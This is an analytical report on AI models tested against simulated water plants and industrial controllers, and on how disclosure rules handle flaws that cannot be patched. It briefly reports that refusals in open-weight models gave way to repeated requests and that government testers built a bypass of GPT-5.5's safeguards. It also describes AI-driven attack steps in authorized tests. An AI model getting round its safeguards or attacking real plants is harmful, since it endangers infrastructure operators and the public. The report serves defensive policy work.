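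Anthropic's work with Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory, had a defensive purpose. In summer 2025, PNNL researchers used Claude Sonnet 4 to re-enact attacks on a detailed water treatment plant model that PNNL runs for CISA. Defenders re-enact attacks to find gaps in their protection, then repeat them after making changes to see whether the changes helped. Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* gives PNNL's estimate that Claude reduced the work from several weeks to three hours. It also describes how Claude switched to another known technique when one of the researchers' tools for getting past a Windows security feature failed.

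The three-hour figure measures speed, not how often an unaided model would succeed. The researchers had built software that turned plain instructions into chains of attack steps, with some of the tools already written. But even a year-old model apparently made skilled people much faster.

### What the testers published and what they left out

| Test | Published | Left out of the public accounts | Reason given |
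|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling Tower | Number of steps, average and best results, kind of step where models got stuck | Prompts, full transcripts and a copy of the range | None in AISI's posts |
| Booz Allen's laboratory plant | Diagram of the test network, objectives met, time of one run, several incidents | Prompts, exploit code and full transcripts | None reported |
| PLCBench | Results by controller and process, the main prompt, task templates, scoring method | Runnable attack scripts, exact successful commands, full records of successful attacks | Other people could replay them |
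| Water plant model | Claude version, outline of the software around it, estimated time saved, one incident | Plant layout, prompts, tools and success rate | None in Anthropic's post |

Only Zhou and colleagues explain why they withheld material, and their reason would apply equally to a controller replaced every three years. The others may have withheld material for safety, to protect a test they want to reuse, or because it seemed too dull for a blog post or news article, so their silence isn't evidence that experts consider such material too dangerous to release.

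### Who can use a score

An attacker learns little from hearing that a model completed Cooling Tower. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) argues that the risk comes increasingly from the whole system, which includes the model, its tools, the software that runs it and the freedom it has to act. If so, somebody who knows only the model's name and score still has most of the work to do.

However, scores can help an attacker choose a model. In July, AISI published estimates that a 100-million-token run cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, both of which anyone can download. It added that safeguards had hardly interfered with the tests, and that repeating a refused request a few times was enough to get past the refusal. But an attacker could learn the same things in an afternoon by trying the models, and governments need the comparison to decide how to respond to such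 releases.

The accounts published with a score need more care than the score itself. Pogorelec reports that one of the models found a gateway with open, logged-in connections to fourteen industrial devices, including every PLC it had identified. Whoever controlled the gateway could send commands to the PLCs and falsify what operators saw. An attacker might learn from this that gateways are good targets, but Claude had worked that out in Monterrey without reading about the test. An owner learns to check whether one machine in the plant holds the same kind of connections and whether they have to stay open.

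A plant owner can do almost nothing with the score alone, because it doesn't show which controllers are exposed, which settings stopped a model or which network link to close. At most, the plant's security staff can use it to argue for a larger budget. In an April post, AISI advised applying updates regularly, controlling access, configuring systems securely and keeping logs. That advice is sensible for an office network, but regular updates are the hardest of the four for plants, and the post included no alternative for equipment that can't be updated.

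AISI could make its plant scores more useful, without revealing an attack, by reporting how results change when a compensating control is added to the simulated plant. If separating one part of the network reduced completions from three in ten to none, owners would know what to do first. AISI has said that it plans ranges with monitoring and active defences. It may find results similar to those in Booz Allen's test, where firewalls, network separation and security software slowed the models or raised alarms, but the models often found another route.

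### Whether outsiders can check the results

AISI has good reason to keep Cooling Tower private. If the range were public, developers could train models on it, perhaps by accident, and later scores would partly measure memory. But readers have to take the test's difficulty on trust. The estimated time a human expert would need for The Last Ones was 14 hours in the March paper but 20 in AISI's posts from April onwards. AISI may have improved its estimate, but it hasn't explained the change in its posts, and outsiders can't tell which number is better.

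In July, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested the Chinese model Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes results from The Last Ones. Testing with another government's institute can provide a partial check, since the two institutes can catch each other's errors in running a shared test but could both overlook a weakness in its design.

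*AgentCyberRange* (2026) instead provides an open set of ranges that anyone can use to repeat the results. It found that AI systems varied a lot from run to run and often missed parts of the network, which is a good reason to let other people repeat such tests. Its ranges resemble corporate networks. An open plant range would give attackers somewhere to practise, but they can already buy a second-hand PLC, and a simulated plant need not copy a real one.

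PLCBench falls between these approaches. Its scoring program applies fixed rules to recorded network traffic and process data, so the same records always produce the same result, and no person or AI model has to judge them. Other researchers will be able to examine the rules and run a software-only version, but they won't be able to confirm the 75 successes because Zhou and colleagues are withholding the full records of successful attacks. Showing those records to another laboratory in confidence would solve most of this problem.

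Booz Allen's result is hard for outsiders to check. It needs checking more than most because the company works for the US government and has used its other tests to urge Washington to speed up both offensive and defensive AI. Its figures may well be right, and they fit AISI's trend, but an owner should not plan around a 16-minute warning time based on a single laboratory run.

### How long withholding a method helps

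Testers who publish a score but withhold the method are relying on attackers not to work out the method themselves. Open-weight models make this less safe to rely on, because anyone can download, modify and run them without supervision. In July, AISI found that the leading open-weight models matched the cyber abilities of the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. CAISI judged GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, to be about as capable at cyber tasks as Opus 4.6 from February.

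Kimi K3, released five months after Opus 4.6, fits the same pattern. It reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, about as far as Opus 4.6's 16 steps. It also completed the range once in ten attempts, little more than three months after Anthropic announced the first model to do so. No similar comparison exists for plants. AISI said results on its other ranges were broadly consistent, but it gave no open-weight score for Cooling Tower, the score plant owners would most want.

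If the lag of four to seven months held, an open-weight model would match the first Cooling Tower completion between September and December 2026. It could take longer. AISI warned that its estimate did not predict whether open models would repeat the recent jump by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and Kimi K3 was still far behind the best American models, which averaged 28.5 steps.

Whether secrecy lasts seven months or two years hardly matters compared with the life of a controller. If owners replace or shield 5% of vulnerable devices a year, they will have dealt with about 3% after seven months and less than 10% after two years. At 1% a year, the figures are 0.6% and 2%. Almost all the equipment that was vulnerable when a tester decided to withhold a method will still be vulnerable when a free model can find a similar one. That model will remain available for the rest of the controller's life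 because nobody can withdraw it.

Some attackers won't have to wait that long. The Decoder reports that AISI's testers took six hours to develop a way round GPT-5.5's safeguards that worked on every malicious cyber request they tried. OpenAI then updated its protections. The person who attacked the Monterrey utility used commercial models. Models can also get better at attacks without learning from leaked methods. Anthropic says it did not train Claude Opus 5 specifically for cyber tasks, and attributes its skill in them to general improvement.

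A method that depends on human expertise may stay secret for longer. Forescout's researcher had to steer Opus 4.6 through the WAGO attack, so an open model of equal ability would presumably need the same help. Withholding the researcher's insight could then protect owners until models no longer needed it, which may take longer than open models take to match Opus 4.6. Withholding a subtle flaw that few people would think to look for could also protect owners for longer.

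AISI describes the lag as time for defenders to prepare. Seven months is far too short to replace a plant's controllers, but it is long enough to find a forgotten modem, change default passwords or turn a key switch. Owners can use that time only if someone warns them at the start, and a tester can do so without releasing the method.

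## What disclosure rules say when no fix will come

Whether anyone warns the owners early often depends on the disclosure rules the tester follows. Under most of these rules, the tester sets a publication date and the vendor tries to release a patch before then. This suits software that a vendor can patch, but not a controller with a permanent flaw. The controller's vendor may be unwilling or unable to fix it, and some rules treat these two situations very differently.

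The rules also cover only flaw reports. None of the rules compared here sets a date for publishing a test score or the prompts and tools behind an AI attack.

### Vendors that refuse and vendors that can't

CERT/CC, the US centre that passes flaw reports to vendors, has had a deadline for publishing flaws since 2000. Government Technology reported at the time that CERT/CC would publish them after 45 days, in most cases with or without a patch, but would continue to withhold exploit code. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* keeps the 45-day deadline but gives CERT/CC the final decision on whether to publish earlier or later. CERT/CC treats a vendor's silence or denial that the flaw exists as a reason to publish early. The vendor gets longer if the repair requires changing a standard, as with the train brake link. CERT/CC can also warn critical infrastructure sites in advance if it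 believes they are at risk, and it can decline to publish at all.

ICS-CERT, the forerunner of CISA, had a looser rule. Its policy, quoted by Chemical Facility Security News (2016), said it "may" publish 45 days after first contacting a vendor that was unresponsive or would not set a reasonable timetable, even if no patch existed. CISA kept nearly the same terms, at least until 2025. The word "may" also lets the agency wait much longer, as it did for 13 years with the brake flaw. In 2015, ICS-CERT resolved only 27% of its control-system cases within 50 days, and 29% were still open after 200.

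AI companies now have their own rules for disclosing the flaws their models find. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the company's disclosure deadline from 90 days to 30 for high- and critical-severity flaws and to 45 for the rest, starting with reports sent on 1 January 2027. Anthropic says it is doing this because a bug one model can find is increasingly likely to be found by another. But it will agree a timetable with the vendor, with no set maximum, for flaws in critical infrastructure and other software that is hard to update, and for flaws that require a change to a specification.

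The full policy, Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, is stricter with vendors that don't answer. If a vendor hasn't replied after 15 days, Anthropic aims to bring in an outside coordinator, and it then publishes when the deadline expires. The policy covers closed-source products only where Anthropic is authorised to study them, which may exclude much PLC firmware.

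Google, by contrast, has removed most exceptions to its disclosure deadline. In *Policy and Disclosure*, Silvanovich (2026) announced that Project Zero, Google's team of flaw researchers, would publish every flaw 90 days after reporting it, whether or not the vendor has fixed it. The period falls to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and 30 days on 3 January 2028. With AI, the team had gone from finding a few flaws a year to several a week in some products, and negotiating over each one was becoming unmanageable. The deadline does not depend on severity, because attackers are no less likely to find a minor flaw.

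Project Zero still allows rare exceptions for hardware. It made one for Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in the design of computer processors, and Silvanovich expects to make others. A permanent defect in a PLC might qualify, but its vendor could not count on an exception.

OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) sets no fixed deadline. OpenAI normally publishes only with the vendor's consent, but can publish without it if attackers are using the flaw, or if the vendor is unreachable or has not acted with appropriate diligence. It can also inform CISA or a similar body instead of the public. A vendor that cannot patch but replies promptly and writes sensible instructions has arguably been diligent. If that vendor refuses consent, the flaw could stay secret indefinitely, unless OpenAI decides publication is essential to the public interest.

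| Rule | Usual deadline | Vendor refuses to act | Vendor cannot patch | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 days | Early publication possible | Longer if a standard must change | CERT/CC |
| CISA | 45 days, optional | Publication allowed | No separate deadline | CISA |
| Anthropic, from 2027 | 30 or 45 days | Publication at the deadline | Negotiated for critical infrastructure | Anthropic, after talks with the vendor |
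| Google's Project Zero | 90 days, falling to 30 | Publication at the deadline | The same, with rare exceptions | Google |
| OpenAI | None | Publication allowed | Usually needs the vendor's consent | OpenAI and the vendor |

### What EU law requires of the manufacturer

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act puts duties on manufacturers, not on the people who find flaws in their products. HackerOne's *Global Vulnerability Policy Map* lists the Act as requiring manufacturers to have a coordinated disclosure policy, with full compliance due in December 2027. Reporting duties start earlier, on 11 September 2026.

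Under the text adopted in 2024, a manufacturer that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must warn a national response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, within 24 hours. It must send a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days after a fix or mitigation becomes available. It must also tell affected users about the flaw and, where necessary, any protection they can apply. If it fails to tell them in time, the national team can do so.

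These duties suit old plant equipment in two ways. Users are entitled to a warning even if no patch will ever exist, and the reporting duties, unlike most of the Act's other requirements, cover products sold before December 2027.

But the duties begin only when somebody exploits the flaw. If an AI system finds a flaw during laboratory testing and nobody has used it in an attack, the manufacturer does not have to report it. If the Act had applied to the Rockwell key throughout, it would have required a warning once Rockwell learned of the attacks, but not when Claroty reported the flaw in 2019.

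In exceptional cases, for instance at the manufacturer's request, the Act also lets the national team that receives a report delay passing it to its counterparts in other EU countries. The team needs a justified security reason and can wait only as long as strictly necessary. The delay applies only to sharing among authorities and does not excuse the manufacturer from warning its users.

### The backlog at Anthropic

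A deadline also works only if the finder keeps to it. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to its strongest models to look for flaws in important software. Anthropic reports some of the flaws found to open-source maintainers and tracks them in a public ledger.

In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Patrick Garrity counted 217 findings that the ledger marked as fixed on 2 November. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that another 4,866 had gone to maintainers but were not marked fixed. By this count, maintainers had fixed about 4% of the flaws reported to them.

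Anthropic counts 629 findings as patched out of 5,087 reported, or about 12%. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that the 629 include every finding for which maintainers have released a fix, even if they never replied to the report, and that only 217 of these have the status "fixed" in the ledger. The higher number is probably the better guide to how much code is safe. Both figures make the maintainers look slower than they are, because the ledger had grown by 4,613 entries in under two months and many of the reports must have been recent.

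The ledger also had more than 1,600 duplicates, up from two in September. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* defines a duplicate as a finding that turned out to be the same bug as another of Anthropic's own, so the count doesn't measure how often outsiders rediscover a flaw. VulnCheck, however, saw the duplicates as confirming its warning that other people would find and fix the flaws while they waited. The duplicates may mean that similar models keep finding the same bugs, which would be worrying if attackers use similar models. But some could just be two reports of one crash.

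Anthropic has not always kept to its deadlines. In June, VulnCheck found ten flaws that were still unpublished after the 90-day limit. In November, Anthropic gave the maintainers of overdue high- and critical-severity flaws another 30 days. Zorz (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* that those flaws had already passed a deadline three times as long as the new one.

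The ledger covers only open-source software, so none of this directly measures how plant vendors would respond. But some of that software ends up in plants, including open62541, which implements OPC UA, a common industrial protocol. As with Nucleus, a fix to the shared code does not reach plants by itself, so a flaw listed as "patched" in the ledger could remain permanently in a discontinued controller.

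### What a deadline does without a patch

For ordinary software, a deadline puts pressure on the vendor and gives it time to write a patch. When no patch is possible, a deadline can still push the vendor to offer other protections, such as tested firewall instructions or a proxy like the one Rockwell offered. But the delay helps only people who know about the flaw, usually the finder and the vendor. An owner who has one maintenance stop a year can't use a 90-day delay to prepare if the warning arrives on day 90.

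Even at ten times RAND's long-run rediscovery rate, cutting the wait from 90 days to 30 lowers the chance that someone else finds the flaw only from 9% to 3%. That reduction may be worth less than giving the vendor two more months to trace customers through its old integrators. If the vendor does nothing with those months, the shorter wait is better because it still lowers the risk slightly.

Vendors consulted by Silvanovich also warned that companies unable to meet a deadline might stop trying, which was one reason Google decided to shorten its deadline in stages. The danger seems greater for a PLC maker, since it can't repair a hardware defect in 30 days. A more useful target would be a tested compensating control and a notice to owners, which a vendor can often produce in that time. Silvanovich urges vendors to plan such responses anyway, because defenders won't necessarily be the first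 to find a flaw.

CERT/CC argues against the suggestion that it should keep quiet when no fix exists. In its experience, people who find flaws and see no responsible way to disclose them often feel they have to publish on their own to force the vendor to act. Peterson gave much the same reason for Project Basecamp, so a policy of permanent silence could lead to more such releases.

Anthropic's policy also has a gap for flaws that are never patched. Anthropic aims to share details with defenders at the deadline, but generally withholds full technical details until 30 days after a patch is available. If no patch comes, the 30 days never start, and someone would have to decide whether to release the full details at the deadline, on a negotiated date or never.

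### Between publication and silence

A finder who wants to warn owners without making the finding public can go through a sector information centre such as WaterISAC. A large utility probably has someone who reads the notices and can ask follow-up questions. A small one may not be a member, or may have nobody to act on a notice that it cannot forward to its contractor. The restricted Aurora warnings also did not reach some of the people who needed them.

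Project Glasswing had a similar problem, because it gave its advantages to about 50 large organisations. Quartz (2026) reports that Josh Gottheimer, a member of Congress, told Anthropic that no contract should stop an organisation from warning others about urgent risks. The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* reports that Anthropic then loosened the restriction. This makes the sharing fairer, but each additional recipient could leak the findings.

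Selected partners can also prepare protection for people who never see the warning. In October, OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* described how its partners, including the internet company Cloudflare, prepared protections against critical flaws in PHP, a programming language used for websites, before anyone disclosed them. The security company Wiz had independently found the same flaws, so they were not completely secret. In principle, firewall makers could do this for plants. A small utility might then receive a blocking rule automatically if it had a suitable firewall, but many of the stations attacked in July had none. *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) says that maintainers decide who learns first under OpenAI's wider plan. For a PLC, the vendor would decide, and it may not know who its customers are.

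An advisory with mitigations but no technical detail reaches everyone. This is probably the best option for a small utility, because a contractor can follow an instruction like "block this port" in an afternoon. A large utility may want more detail, since its engineers have to judge whether the block is worth the disruption and can't test it properly without knowing what it should stop. Attackers can also tell from the instruction roughly where to look. Silvanovich says AI can work out many flaws from a patch almost immediately, so leaving out the details may delay a capable attacker only briefly.

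Reports that describe a class of weakness without naming products give attackers less information. A tester could report that several controllers accept overlong usernames without saying which ones. A large utility could then ask all its suppliers whether their controllers have this weakness and make the answer a condition of its next purchase. WaterISAC already suggests that its members consider how well suppliers handle flaw reports when choosing what to buy. But a small utility would learn almost nothing about its own pump, and no particular vendor would feel any pressure. An attacker with an AI system could still try overlong usernames on every controller they can obtain.

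In a trial that began in July 2025, Project Zero lists the vendor, product and deadline within about a week of reporting a flaw, but does not describe the flaw (Willis, 2025). Google's AI flaw finder, Big Sleep, joined the trial. If plant products appeared on such a list, a large utility could reserve time at its next outage, but a small one would learn only that something was wrong with its controller. Attackers would learn that too, and they would have a long time to search for the flaw because the equipment will stay in use for decades.

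A finder can also publish a hash, a short string of characters computed from a document. Anyone who later receives the document can recompute the hash and check that it matches, but nobody can realistically recover the text from the hash. Each entry in Anthropic's ledger publicly shows only a hash and a date until Anthropic reports the bug to the maintainer. Anthropic then adds the severity, and it names the project and type of bug only when the disclosure period ends.

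A hash proves that the finder had written a particular report by the time the hash appeared, which can settle a dispute about who knew what, but it does not prove that the report is correct or protect utilities of any size. The date beside the hash doesn't prove much either, because Anthropic takes it from its own records and it can be earlier than the hash. Hashes are more useful for test results. If Zhou and colleagues published hashes of the attack records they are withholding from PLCBench, a laboratory that later received those records in confidence could confirm that nobody had altered them.

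The last option is to publish everything at a later date. A large utility that knows the date can plan its replacements around it, but a small one may not have the money to replace equipment early. Waiting until most of the equipment is gone would take decades, and the people who promised to publish may have left by then. Anthropic's overdue reports show that even a 90-day deadline can slip.

### One flaw under two rules

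Suppose an AI system tests a pump controller with its vendor's permission and finds a fixed password in a maintenance service. The password is stored in read-only memory, so no patch is possible. Owners can block the service with a firewall, but 2,000 of the 6,000 controllers in use connect through cellular modems that have no firewall. The finder rates the flaw as high severity and reports it on 1 March 2027. There is no sign of an attack. The vendor confirms the flaw within days and begins writing instructions for blocking the service.

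Under Project Zero's policy, Google publishes the details 60 days later, on 30 April. The vendor can ask for a hardware exception, but Google decides whether to grant one. If the vendor sends out its instructions on 1 April, a large utility with its own firewall team has 29 days to apply them, which should be enough. A small utility whose contractor next visits in June will be exposed for several weeks after the details are public. The 2,000 controllers behind modems will stay exposed until their owners buy gateways. The policy doesn't require Google to leave out the password, even though owners don't need it.

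Under Anthropic's policy, the usual date would be 31 March, but the exception for critical infrastructure probably applies. The vendor might propose waiting until a replacement goes on sale in December 2028, 21 months after the report. If owners remove 5% of the controllers a year, about 5,500 would still be in use then. The chance that somebody else had found the password would be about 6% at RAND's long-run rate and 47% at ten times that rate. During the wait, owners who could have blocked the service in an afternoon would not know to do so.

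Anthropic could refuse and insist that the vendor publish the instructions on 31 March, without the password. Owners with firewalls could then act a month before Google's date, and the others could start budgeting for gateways. A skilled attacker might still work out from the instructions which service to examine, and could buy a second-hand controller to find the password. Less skilled attackers would have a harder time than if Google had published the password. Anthropic and the vendor would still have to agree on when, if ever, to release the rest.
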